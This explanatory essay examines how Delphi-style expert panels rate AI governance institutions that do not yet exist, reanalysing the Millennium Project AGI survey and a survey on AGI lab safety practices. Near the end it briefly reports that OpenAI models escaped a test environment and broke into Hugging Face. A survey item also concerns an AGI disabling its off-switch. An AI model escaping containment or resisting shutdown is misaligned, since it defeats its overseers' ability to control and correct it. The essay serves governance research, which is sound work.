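# How much structured expert elicitation can reveal about governance institutions that have never existed

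## How experts are asked to judge institutions that do not exist

In structured expert elicitation, organisers decide in advance what to ask experts, what scale the experts will answer on and how to combine the answers. Researchers in medicine, engineering and public policy use it where measurements are scarce. Some have also used it to assess proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), asking panels to rate international bodies that so far exist only as descriptions. Readers disagree about how to interpret these ratings. Some treat a rating as an estimate of how well the body would work, while others treat it as a measure of support or a way to map disagreement. Sceptics argue that expert opinion shows little about performance if nobody has checked it against outcomes.

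At the end of 2023 the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, asked a panel how effective it would be to gather the most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised computing centres, under a treaty that gave every party the same right of access. Its branches had recruited the panel from well beyond the AI field. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that, of the 180 people who responded, 14% rated the idea's effectiveness very high, 28% high, 23% "50/50", 23% low and 13% very low.

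Nobody has signed such a treaty or built such a centre, so there is no record of smuggled chips, failed inspections or prevented accidents to check the answers against. An election forecast can be checked after the vote, but no event will show which of the 180 were right unless governments create the centres. Even then, the outcome will test only the version they chose to build.

Supervised computing centres are one idea among dozens. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, most of which borrow from an existing organisation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research and reports on it to governments without telling them what to do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI counterpart, a commission that would establish a scientific position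 on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that civilian material does not go into weapons, and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Its AI counterpart would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states pay jointly for machines that few could afford alone. An AI project like it would pool researchers, computing power and access to models for work on safety. Ho and colleagues also propose a partnership to spread access to AI, with Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, as one precedent.

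### The Delphi procedure

The Millennium Project's survey used a form of Delphi, a method in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked largely on military questions, developed it in the 1950s and early 1960s. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, recalls that RAND staff had earlier tried to find the best way to combine the published forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which they could check against the results within a day.

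The Delphi experiment that followed had no such check. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Further questionnaires narrowed the range to 167 to 360, but no actual attack ever tested these estimates. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the method's aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

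Delphi was designed to avoid the faults of committees. Studies of small groups had shown that the member who talks most tends to sway the rest, and that influence over the group does not correlate significantly with competence. Members of a Delphi panel therefore answer privately, and the organisers pass on their answers without names, as Dalkey (1967) explains in *Delphi*. Committees also produce a good deal of irrelevant talk, which Delphi organisers cut by feeding back a summary. Finally, committees favour compromise, but a Delphi does not require agreement. The organisers report a statistic, and a spread of opinion at the end is normal.

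In a classic exercise with numerical answers, each member first answers alone. In the second round, the organisers send everyone the median (the middle answer when all are ranked) and the interquartile range (the span that holds the middle half), and members may revise their answers. Anyone whose new answer is still outside the range gives a reason. In the third round, members read a summary of those reasons and revise again, and the remaining outliers explain why the opposing arguments failed to persuade them. In the fourth round, members read these criticisms and give their final answers, and the organisers take the median as the group's view.

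In a hypothetical round, five experts rate the supervised computing centres from 1 (useless) to 10 (fully effective). The organisers ask the experts who gave the lowest and highest ratings for their reasons, and then all five rate the centres again.

| Expert | First rating | Reason passed to the group | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Countries outside the treaty would build centres of their own | 2 |
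| B | 4 | | 4 |
| C | 5 | | 4 |
| D | 8 | | 6 |
| E | 9 | Few factories make these chips, so inspectors could trace them | 7 |

The median falls from 5 to 4 and the interquartile range shrinks from 4–8 to 4–6. This happened because C, D and E found A's argument persuasive. Nobody learned anything about how the centres perform, since none exists yet. If E had written the more persuasive paragraph, the median might have risen. How large the change looks also depends on the statistic. The top-two share, which is the percentage of experts choosing either of the two highest points on the scale, falls from 20% to zero, while the median falls by only one point.

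Panels usually converge in this way, and it is easy to mistake their agreement for evidence that the answer is right. *Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) reports a panel on automation that estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ranged from 1975 to 2100. By the fourth round the median was 1990 and the interquartile range was 1985 to 2000, but no such machine existed in either 1985 or 2000. Dalkey wrote that the median moved towards the truth more often than not when the organisers could check the answers, but that when they could not, "all we can say is that opinions do converge".

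It is unclear how much of the convergence comes from the feedback. In one RAND exercise, 23 people answered twenty factual questions and then revised their answers with the usual feedback, while 11 others answered the same questions again without seeing the group's figures or their own earlier replies. The two groups converged to a similar degree on all but two questions, and the second group was just as accurate. Dalkey concluded that much of the convergence came from simply rethinking the answers. Feedback did have some effect, since the second interquartile range fell inside the first on all twenty questions with feedback but on only thirteen without it.

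### Real-time, policy and single-round versions

A real-time Delphi is an online Delphi without rounds, in which members can edit their answers until it closes. The software updates the group's figures after each submission and shows them alongside the reasons others have given. Linstone and Turoff already used the name for conferences run through a computer in *The Delphi Method*, the handbook they edited in 1975. An early web version was a Millennium Project study of energy, and Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, judged its information comparable to that from the slower method with rounds. The 2023 survey on AI ran this way for about six weeks.

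A drawback of this speed is that members who join at different times see different group results, as Steiner (2026) points out in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*. In the invented panel, if C answers after A and B, the screen shows a median of 4, but if C gives the same answer after D and E, it shows 8. C may come back later and see the full set, but nothing requires a busy expert to do so. Organisers can reduce this effect by hiding the results until a certain number of people have answered, an option in the software that Steiner and his colleagues built.

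A policy Delphi is meant to bring out options, arguments and disagreements rather than produce a consensus or a forecast. Murray Turoff, who introduced it in 1969, thought that a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". Members can add options to the list, and the organisers collect the strongest case on each side. Turoff's rating scales have no neutral point because he wanted people to think an issue through until they could take a side, though they could still answer "no judgment".

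Many surveys have a single round and give experts no feedback. Each expert fills in one questionnaire, and the organisers publish the totals. The invented panel would have stopped at its first column, with a median of 5. The advantage is that the answers stay independent of one another, but E never reads A's objection, and nobody with an extreme view has to defend it.

### Effectiveness, desirability and likelihood

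Questions about untried bodies are often ambiguous, and none of these procedures fixes that. Effectiveness is how well a body would do its job if it existed. Desirability is whether it should exist, considering its costs and side effects as well as its effectiveness. Likelihood is the chance that governments will create it.

The answers can differ. Supervised computing centres might stop a reckless project and still be a bad idea, because they gave too much power to whoever ran them or, as one member of the Millennium Project's panel objected, because they would limit economic growth. They might also be both effective and desirable, but governments might never agree to create them. The questions also differ in what could settle them. A forecast that governments will found a body by 2035 can be checked in 2035. Effectiveness can be judged only after the body has run for some years, and desirability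 depends partly on values that no observation can decide. Gordon adds that the questions may call for different experts: forecasting a technology takes people close to the research, judging desirability has a moral and political side, and choosing the means to an end takes some knowledge of what is politically possible.

In practice, people sometimes answer a different question from the one asked. The Millennium Project also asked how effective it would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can tackle new problems about as well as people or better, emerged from the interactions of many developers without anyone owning it. Of 187 respondents, 84 chose high or very high. One participant wrote, "This will probably happen anyway", which is about likelihood, though the same participant went on to favour open, decentralised models on grounds of safety. Another gave the idea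 a "50/50", citing the lack of "very serious foresight work". The label "50/50" encourages this confusion because, on a scale of effectiveness, it could mean that the arrangement would half work, that it has an even chance of working, that it has an even chance of coming about, or that the respondent does not know.

Specialists in the method have also blurred these distinctions. Gordon's sample question asks a panel to rate ways of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons from 1 to 10, where 10 means the most "effective and practical". Someone who believes that military intervention would work but that no government would attempt it can't express that opinion in a single rating. Turoff separated desirability from feasibility, and noted that panels usually find many options desirable but unfeasible, or the reverse. But he subtitled his desirability scale "Effectiveness or Benefits", which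 mixes whether an option is desirable with whether it would work.

Separate scales are workable. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 110 experts considered the future of European football after the COVID-19 outbreak. One of its 15 statements was that a salary cap for professional players had been introduced. For each statement, the experts gave its probability, its desirability and the impact it would have if it came true, and then their confidence in their own assessment. Readers can at least tell an expert who thinks a salary cap would change little from one who thinks it will never be introduced.

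### What each expert fills in

Even when experts are asked only about effectiveness, they must judge how well a body would work if it existed, and a sentence or two is not enough to define that body. The literature on proposed AI institutions leaves open whether members would vote by majority or consensus, whether one organisation would hold the powers or several would share them, and how anyone would update the mandate as the technology changed. Ho and colleagues say only that their standard-setting body may monitor compliance, and they ask how it could induce states to take part. The Millennium Project's question on computing centres mentions neither a budget nor a penalty for breaking the treaty.

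Respondents' comments show that they fill in missing details themselves. One assumed that countries would stay outside the computing treaty and build unregulated AGI there. Another assumed that anyone with a high-end gaming computer can already develop AI systems, so locking up special chips would achieve little. A third saw the centres as a rich target for hackers and thought the UN would have to protect them with the best cyber security on earth. Of 184 respondents, 85 gave a high or very high effectiveness rating to a UN agency for AGI that would share some functions with existing organisations. One participant thought this agency could be effective if it added auditable open-source platforms, and so was judging a somewhat different agency from the one described.

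The state of AI is probably the hardest missing detail for experts to fill in. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. An expert who imagines the centres opening next year, when a handful of companies can train the most capable systems, is picturing an easier task for them than an expert who imagines them opening a decade later.

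Experts can also interpret the "if" in more than one way. Some may imagine the body operating amid today's political rivalries and ask how well it would work. Others may reason that the great powers would sign such a treaty only after their relations had greatly improved, or after a frightening accident, and that the centres would then have willing members. On the second reading, a body can get a high rating partly because it is so unlikely to be created that it would exist only under favourable conditions. Both readings are reasonable, and the question's wording does not specify which to use.

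Experts who agree about how an institution would perform can still rate it very differently if they interpret the question differently. Suppose two experts agree that a strong version of the computing centres, with every chip-making country inside the treaty and inspectors free to enter any site, deserves 9 out of 10, and that a weak version deserves 2. The first assumes the question is about the strong version and answers 9. The second thinks the strong version has a 30% chance of being the one created and the weak version 70%, and answers with the average, 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2, or about 4. Their ratings differ by about five points. Two experts can also give the same rating while imagining quite different bodies.

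Organisers can narrow the gap by writing down the assumptions. Turoff mentions policy Delphis that give members a scenario to accept, such as a rate of inflation, and others in which members first vote on the assumptions. For an AI body, the scenario would have to specify at least its membership, powers, funding and the capabilities of the systems it oversees. The rating would be easier to interpret, but it would apply only to that version of the body, which governments might never build.

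## The view that a structured panel is the best evidence available

Some researchers accept that such questions are ambiguous but still treat a panel's answers as evidence of how well an institution would work. Governments cannot test a treaty on AGI before they sign it, but people who have inspected nuclear sites, negotiated treaties or built AI systems have knowledge that is relevant to the decision. These researchers think it is better to question such people carefully and use their answers provisionally than to decide without them.

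### Helmer and Rescher's argument

Olaf Helmer, who ran the RAND bomb experiment with Dalkey, worked out the philosophical case with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a RAND colleague. *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (Helmer and Rescher, 1959) starts from the idea that every science aims to explain and predict objectively. In the exact sciences, explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. Astronomers explain last year's eclipse by deriving it from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and they predict next year's eclipse in the same way.

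Other fields lack such firm laws. In the RAND edition of the paper, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) count engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact. A surgeon may correctly predict that a frail patient will recover badly, although no law of medicine implies it. A historian may convincingly explain why an arms treaty collapsed, even though nobody could have derived the collapse in advance.

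According to Aligica and Herritt (2009) in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, Helmer concluded from this that a prediction need not come from a strict logical derivation, and that the conditions for a good prediction differ from those for a good explanation. Much of the knowledge forecasters need is local, personal or tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to state it fully, so expert judgement counts as an input in its own right. McKiernan (2007) summarises the argument in *Delphi technique*, saying that expert opinion was "a vital and legitimate source of data" wherever science had yet to develop its laws.

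AI governance seems to fit this description. No law of international politics predicts how many states will let inspectors into their computing centres. But a former weapons inspector might recognise a clause that governments will exploit, because she has seen similar clauses fail. A panel can combine her judgement with that of chip designers and diplomats, who know things she does not.

Defenders of panels can also point out that the more technical alternatives rely on judgement too. In the early 1950s, RAND could in principle have used a computer model instead of a panel to answer its question about Soviet bombing. Linstone and Turoff note that the model would have needed extensive, costly data and strained the computers of the day, and that subjective estimates of Soviet intelligence and policies would still have dominated its results. A simulation of the supervised computing centres would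 have the same problem. It would need estimates of the share of countries that join and the chance that inspectors find a hidden chip, and for now those could only come from experts.

This argument justifies treating expert judgement as evidence, but it doesn't establish how much weight a given judgement deserves. Surgeons acquire tacit knowledge by operating on many patients and seeing how they recover. Nobody has watched an AGI treaty succeed or fail, so panel members have to rely on what they know about other treaties and technologies. They may do this well, but the argument from tacit knowledge is weaker when their experience comes from different cases.

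Besides panels, Helmer and Rescher recommended simulation and operational gaming, in which people play the parties to a situation and the organisers watch what happens. For the computing centres, teams could play governments deciding whether to join the treaty, cheat or build centres of their own. The players would still be guessing, but they might discover a way of cheating that nobody answering a questionnaire had thought of. A panel is the best evidence available only if it is better than exercises like this as well as better than an ordinary committee.

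Linstone and Turoff had a related reservation. They thought the paper gave Delphi a very adequate foundation for forecasting technology, but that newer uses needed a broader one. Rating a hypothetical institution is one of these newer uses, since the rating depends on how governments and companies would behave under rules that nobody has written.

### The Millennium Project's study

The Millennium Project's work on AGI is connected to this tradition through Theodore Gordon, who is affiliated with the project and took part in the survey. He and Helmer wrote RAND's 1964 study of long-range forecasting, and at the time they described a "near-vacuum" of tested techniques for looking ten to fifty years ahead.

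In the first phase of the AGI study, the project's researchers asked 55 leading experts from the United States, China, the European Union, Russia, the United Kingdom and Canada 22 questions about the safe development and use of AGI. They wanted to get all the issues "on the table" before asking anyone to rate solutions. They then used the answers to write the second questionnaire, which contained 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models of a global system. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, paid for the first phase.

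This sequence counts in the study's favour, because the options did not simply come from one author's preferences. The organisers still decided which ideas to turn into questions and how to combine them. The published results do not link each model to the experts whose views inspired it, so readers cannot tell whether a model reflects a common opinion among the 55 or one expert's suggestion.

The real-time Delphi ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project recruited politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AGI specialists, reasoning that global governance would need all of them. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. They gave 2,109 numerical and written answers.

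Participants rated the 41 requirements on a scale up to 10, and the organisers reported the share who gave each one a 9 or 10. The highest share, 75%, was for a rule that an AGI cannot disable the human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention. Requiring an AGI to identify itself as AI and never as a person received 74%. The lowest share, 28%, was for learning from the verification systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties.

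For the five models, participants used the scale from "very high" to "very low" effectiveness, and the published ranking gives the top-two share for each:

- **51%:** a multi-stakeholder body, with businesses, academics and non-governmental organisations alongside governments. Narrow AI systems, each built for a limited purpose, would carry out its functions and report back to the humans in charge.
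- **47%:** a UN AGI agency that leaves some functions to the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme.
- **45%:** the decentralised emergence of an AGI that no one owns.
- **42%:** the internationally supervised computing centres.
- **41%:** a UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI, including the most advanced models of the time, and another just for AGI.

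The panel was more enthusiastic about particular safeguards than about any institution that might enforce them. Of the 41 requirements, 24 received one of the top two ratings from at least 49% of respondents, while only one of the institutional models did. This was despite the top two ratings being harder to reach for requirements, where they meant a 9 or 10 on a long scale, than for models, where they were two of five labels. Respondents rated the requirements on whether to include them and the models on how well they would work, so someone could easily want an off-switch and still doubt that the UN could make a military laboratory install one.

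In some comments, participants used what they knew about real institutions to judge imaginary ones, which is the kind of reasoning Helmer and Rescher had in mind. Asked to describe a model that would work, one participant recommended copying civil aviation, where each country licenses and inspects under international coordination and pilots take tests at least once a year. Another preferred the rules for medicines, under which the producer has to study a product's effects and the authorities can withdraw its licence. A third doubted the UN agency because international monitoring had already struggled with land mines, drugs and biological weapons, even though inspectors can physically examine all of these.

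The reasons for the other ratings are harder to know. For the model that came first, the organisers published 179 ratings but only nine comments. One commenter liked the use of narrow AI but wondered who could monitor millions of AGI developments, comparing the job to one person running all the world's air traffic control. Most people who chose "high" gave no published reason, so readers cannot tell whether they had an answer to this concern.

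### Recalculating the results

The organisers also published how many people chose each label. In the means below, "very high" counts as 5, "high" as 4, "50/50" as 3, "low" as 2 and "very low" as 1.

| Model | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | Total | Top-two share | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body with narrow AIs | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 50.3% | 3.43 |
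| UN AGI agency with other agencies | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 46.2% | 3.29 |
| Decentralised AGI | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 44.9% | 3.26 |
| Supervised computing centres | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 41.7% | 3.07 |
| UN agency with two divisions | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41.1% | 3.16 |

For the multi-stakeholder body, the mean is (5×30 + 4×60 + 3×54 + 2×27 + 1×8) ÷ 179 = 614 ÷ 179, or about 3.43. The top-two shares in the table differ slightly from the published ones because the organisers appear to have added percentages they had already rounded. The first model's 16.8% and 33.5% became 17% and 34%, which add up to 51%, while the exact share is 90 out of 179, or 50.3%.

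Fourth and fifth place swap when the ranking uses means. The computing centres have a slightly higher top-two share than the UN agency with two divisions, but a lower mean. The top-two share does not distinguish "50/50" from "very low", and the two models differ mainly in that part of the scale. Low and very low ratings make up 36% of the answers on the computing centres but only 26% of those on the agency. Even on the top-two share, the agency would have finished fourth if just two more people had rated it "high" instead of "50/50".

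The comments may explain why the two-division agency got so many middling ratings. One participant could not see why separating narrow AI from AGI would be useful, but did not think it would do any harm. Several others said the boundary would be hard to draw. The computing centres divided the panel more sharply, with 75 people choosing the top two categories and 64 the bottom two.

A mean has its own weakness, because it treats the labels as evenly spaced. Some respondents may have felt that "low" was much worse than "50/50", but that "very high" was only slightly better than "high". The multi-stakeholder body would still have the highest mean under any set of numbers that rises from the worst label to the best, because it has the largest share of ratings at "very high", at "high" or better, and at "50/50" or better, and the smallest share at "very low".

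The order of the other models is less secure. Decentralised AGI has more "very high" ratings than the UN AGI agency but also more "very low" ones, so a scoring system that gives extra weight to "very high" ratings would move it into second place. Fourth and fifth place also depend on the spacing between rating levels.

The medians show that the panel was lukewarm. The median answer was "50/50" for four of the five models and "high" for the multi-stakeholder body. But 90 people rated that body "high" or better and 89 rated it "50/50" or worse, so if one person had moved from "high" to "50/50", all five models would have had the same median.

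### Whether the gaps are larger than sampling noise

If another 180 or so people from the same pool had answered, the numbers would have been somewhat different. Statisticians estimate this chance variation with the standard error, and by convention they treat a gap larger than about 1.96 standard errors as more than noise. The calculation assumes that the respondents are random samples from a larger population and that their answers are independent.

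On the top-two share, the gap between first and last place is about 9.2 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.503 × 0.497 ÷ 179 + 0.411 × 0.589 ÷ 190), or about 5.2 points. The gap is smaller than the 10.1 points needed to pass the test, so it could be due to chance.

The means give a different result. The multi-stakeholder body leads the computing centres, which are last on this measure, by 0.36 points on the five-point scale. The individual ratings have standard deviations of about 1.08 and 1.26, which give the gap a standard error of about 0.12. The gap is therefore about 2.9 standard errors and passes easily. The lead over the two-division agency is 0.27 and just passes, although the same pair failed on the top-two share. The mean can detect smaller differences because it uses all five labels, including the "very low" rating that only eight people gave the leading model.

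Five models make ten pairs, and the widest of ten gaps will often look large by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common way to allow for this, raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.81 standard errors. Only the gap between the multi-stakeholder body and the computing centres still exceeds it. On these assumptions, the survey separates the top-ranked model from the bottom-ranked one but does not reliably rank those in between.

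Neither assumption holds. The project's branches and contacts invited people they could reach, and about a third of those who signed in answered no questions, so the respondents were not a random sample of any population. A standard error measures only the variation due to random sampling, so it leaves out any bias in who was invited and who chose to reply. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would have shrunk the standard errors without correcting that bias.

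The answers were not independent either. Largely the same people rated all five models, and at least one compared them along the way, judging the multi-stakeholder body "better than the other two". If generous raters gave high marks to everything, their generosity cancels out in comparisons between models, and the true noise is smaller than the calculation suggests. A correlation of only about 0.17 between people's answers on the first and last models would let the nine-point gap in top-two shares pass the basic test. If the supporters of one model tended to mark down the other, the noise would be larger. Outsiders cannot check because the published counts do not show how each person rated the different models.

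The real-time format also let members influence one another, so a persuasive comment in November could have shifted dozens of ratings in December. If this influence meant that each set of roughly 180 answers carried only as much information as 80 independent ones, even the widest gap between the means would be within the noise. The results do not include first answers alongside final ones, so there is no way to estimate the size of this influence.

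### What the ranking supports

If expert judgement counts as evidence, the survey gives some reason to favour the multi-stakeholder body over the other four models, especially the computing centres. The preference is mild but appears however the answers are scored, though it may partly reflect how the questions were worded and who answered them. The survey gives little reason to rank the UN AGI agency above decentralised AGI, or the computing centres above the two-division agency. It also does little to show that the multi-stakeholder body would work, since nearly half of those who rated it thought its effectiveness would be "50/50" at best.

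The ranking covers only the five models on the questionnaire. Participants suggested many others, including versions of the aviation and medicines systems, and the organisers printed these suggestions at length because they thought condensing them would be a disservice. But nobody rated them, so we don't know whether a civil aviation model would have beaten all five or finished last. A Delphi with successive rounds could have put the most promising suggestions to the panel in the next questionnaire. Linstone and Turoff say that one common reason a Delphi fails is that its structure is too tightly specified to allow other perspectives. The Millennium Project allowed them, but only at the end, when they could no longer affect the ranking.

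A reader who wants to use the study as evidence would do better to keep the ratings and reasons together. A treaty drafter can't do much with a mean of 3.29, but can investigate the third participant's point about land mines and drugs by finding out which inspections failed and whether AI would be harder to inspect. Helmer and Rescher's argument covers knowledge that experts cannot put into words, so a rating without a reason may still contain information, but a stated reason lets other people test part of the rating.

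### Uses of the ranking

The Millennium Project intended its 2024 report for people who make decisions about AGI regulation, advise on them or educate the public. Its opening summary lists the five models in order of the share of panelists who gave each one of the top two ratings. It then turns many of the 41 requirements into recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users, without giving their ratings. The first recommendation for the UN is to learn from the verification systems of three weapons treaties. Only 28% of the panel rated that requirement 9 or 10, the lowest share for any requirement. It was not necessarily unpopular, since many of the others may have given it a 7 or 8, but someone who reads only the summary cannot distinguish it from the requirements that three-quarters of the panel strongly supported.

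*Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025), a book published in August 2025, brought the experts' views, the possible regulations and the rated models to a wider audience. Jerome Glenn is the Millennium Project's chief executive and had also taken part in the survey. The publisher describes an international panel from 47 countries, while the 2024 report counted 65, a number that covers everyone who signed in. The 2024 report's list of participants names people from roughly 47 countries, so the 47 probably covers only those who answered.

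According to The Millennium Project's web page *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, which has the same title as the book, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked Glenn to form and chair a High-Level Expert Panel on AGI because of the study. The council is a group of former Assembly presidents. The panel's members, who served in a personal capacity, included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. Russell had also taken part in the Delphi.

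This is considerable influence for a survey of a few hundred people, but it does not make the ratings more accurate. The web page credits the whole study, which also included the first phase's list of issues and the 41 requirements, and does not single out the ranking. The council may have valued Glenn's overview of the subject and his contacts more than the difference between 51% and 41%.

The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) combines the first two phases with five scenarios for AGI governance up to 2035. It describes the second phase as a survey of 335 people from 65 countries. The organisers' web page says that 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts assessed the requirements and models. But according to the 2024 report, only 229 people answered any of the questions, and between 179 and 190 rated each model. A policymaker who read only the later descriptions would think that nearly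 twice as many people had rated the models as actually did, and might not realise that the ratings date from the last weeks of 2023.

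## The view that ratings measure support, which matters in itself

The Millennium Project's study gained influence although nobody could check its ratings, which suggests that ratings can be useful as a measure of support even if they don't predict performance. Governments have to found an institution, someone has to pay for it, and the companies it supervises have to obey it. All of them are more likely to do so if they approve of it.

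This view appeals to legitimacy, the belief that an institution has a right to make its rules. The political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) argue in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that people are more likely to trust and follow rules that match what citizens want, and that such rules last longer. Unpopular rules provoke opposition and are harder to enforce. Public opinion also limits which options elected politicians can credibly pursue, so it matters even before an institution exists.

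Support can also improve an agency's performance, since inspectors will probably find more hidden chips when the people they inspect cooperate. But a popular agency can still inspect the wrong buildings, so support is at most one cause of success.

The argument also depends on whose support researchers measure. A treaty on computing centres needs support from governments and, in democracies, their voters, while a new committee inside a company needs support from its directors and executives. Experts rarely have the power to create either, so their approval matters mainly if it persuades the people who do. One survey of experts had that purpose.

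### A survey of fifty practices

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, describe a simple path by which good practice becomes law. Companies try out different arrangements, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down and legislators make them compulsory. The researchers wanted to help best practices emerge by finding out which practices already had broad support.

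Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, the researchers invited 92 specialists from AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and other organisations, and 51 replied. They chose people for their expertise and availability, and acknowledged that the list was probably biased towards experts they knew. The survey contained 50 statements, 30 compulsory and 20 optional, about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build AGI. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know".

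On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with each statement, and 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. The most popular practice was assessing a powerful model's risks before deploying it (mean rating 1.90). The least popular was notifying other laboratories before deployment (0.44), the only practice that fewer than half the respondents supported.

The median respondent finished in 11 minutes and respondents gave about 45 ratings each, which works out to roughly 15 seconds per statement. That is long enough to decide whether an idea sounds right, but not to work out how a new committee would behave in a crisis. The short time is a smaller problem if the ratings measure support than if they are forecasts, since many voters and legislators probably give a proposal no more attention.

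Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AGI laboratories. Their views are especially relevant to practices inside those companies, though they answered as individuals and could not commit their employers to anything.

### Three bodies inside the laboratories

Three of the statements proposed bodies or roles that, as far as Schuett and colleagues could tell from public information, no AGI laboratory had at the time. A board risk committee is a permanent committee of directors that oversees how the company manages risk. A chief risk officer is a senior executive responsible for managing it. An internal audit team checks whether the company's risk management works, and reports directly to the board so that senior managers cannot control what it tells the board.

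| Body | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Total | Approval rating | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 20 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 37 | 81.1% | 1.39 |
| Chief risk officer | 19 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38 | 78.9% | 1.38 |
| Internal audit team | 26 | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 51 | 86.3% | 1.29 |

The internal audit team has the highest approval rating (the share of respondents who agreed) but the lowest mean, because the researchers included "I don't know" answers when they calculated percentages and excluded them when they calculated means. Without those answers, approval is 91% for the committee, 88% for the risk officer and 86% for the audit team, the same order as the means. These differences are too small to matter, though. The committee's lead over the audit team is 0.10 points, less than half its standard error.

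The board committee is the clearest case of a body that a laboratory has since created. In 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, with the authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The committee covers safety and security rather than every risk the company runs, but otherwise it closely matches the survey's description. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2026 the foundation announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would join the committee.

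Fewer companies seem to have appointed a chief risk officer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), one of five companies scored 75% for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, and the other four scored zero. All five scored zero for having a central risk function.

Their scores for audit ranged from 5% to 50%. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* was still setting out basic design choices. The auditors might examine dangerous capabilities in the models, the security of the computer systems or the board's oversight. A company could employ them itself, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Some laboratories may already have had an internal audit team, but having one was evidently not yet standard practice.

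The experts supported all three bodies almost equally, so their approval does not explain why companies adopted one sooner than another. There is also no evidence that the survey led OpenAI to create its committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured agreements that preserved the committee's powers. Unlike the 51 experts, who could only make recommendations, those officials could withhold their consent to the restructuring.

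Whether the committee makes OpenAI's models safer is a separate question. In an interview that Fortune (2025) published in November, Kolter confirmed that the committee could request delays, but would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He later testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had held up other releases, and that it had met no pushback.

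This testimony shows that the committee uses its powers. The public does not know what the committee was worried about on those two occasions, or whether the delays prevented any harm.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The coalition Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about earlier containment failures. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee consists of part-time board members.

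The attack does not prove that the committee is ineffective. The models were still being tested, while the two known delays concerned releases. A committee might be good at stopping unsafe releases but have little influence over testing. To judge it, an evaluator would need to know what the company told the committee, what the committee asked for and what changed as a result.

### Abstract statements and crowded rankings

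Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, and thought fewer people would have agreed if the statements had specified exactly how to carry out each practice. The statements also did not specify when laboratories should act, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two and others of a time when AGI was close.

They nevertheless described the high level of agreement as "a feature, not a bug". A survey could first identify the ideas with broad support, and specialists could then work out the details. This is a sensible way to begin, since few experts would review 50 detailed designs. But experts who agree on an idea may no longer agree once its details are specified.

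Suppose half of the 30 people who supported a board risk committee wanted it to have the power to block releases, and the other half wanted it only to give advice. All 30 could honestly agree with the survey's statement. But if each half rejected the other's design, neither design would have more than 15 supporters among the 37 people who answered. The support that matters for legitimacy is for the committee a company actually creates, but the survey measured support only for what the possible versions have in common.

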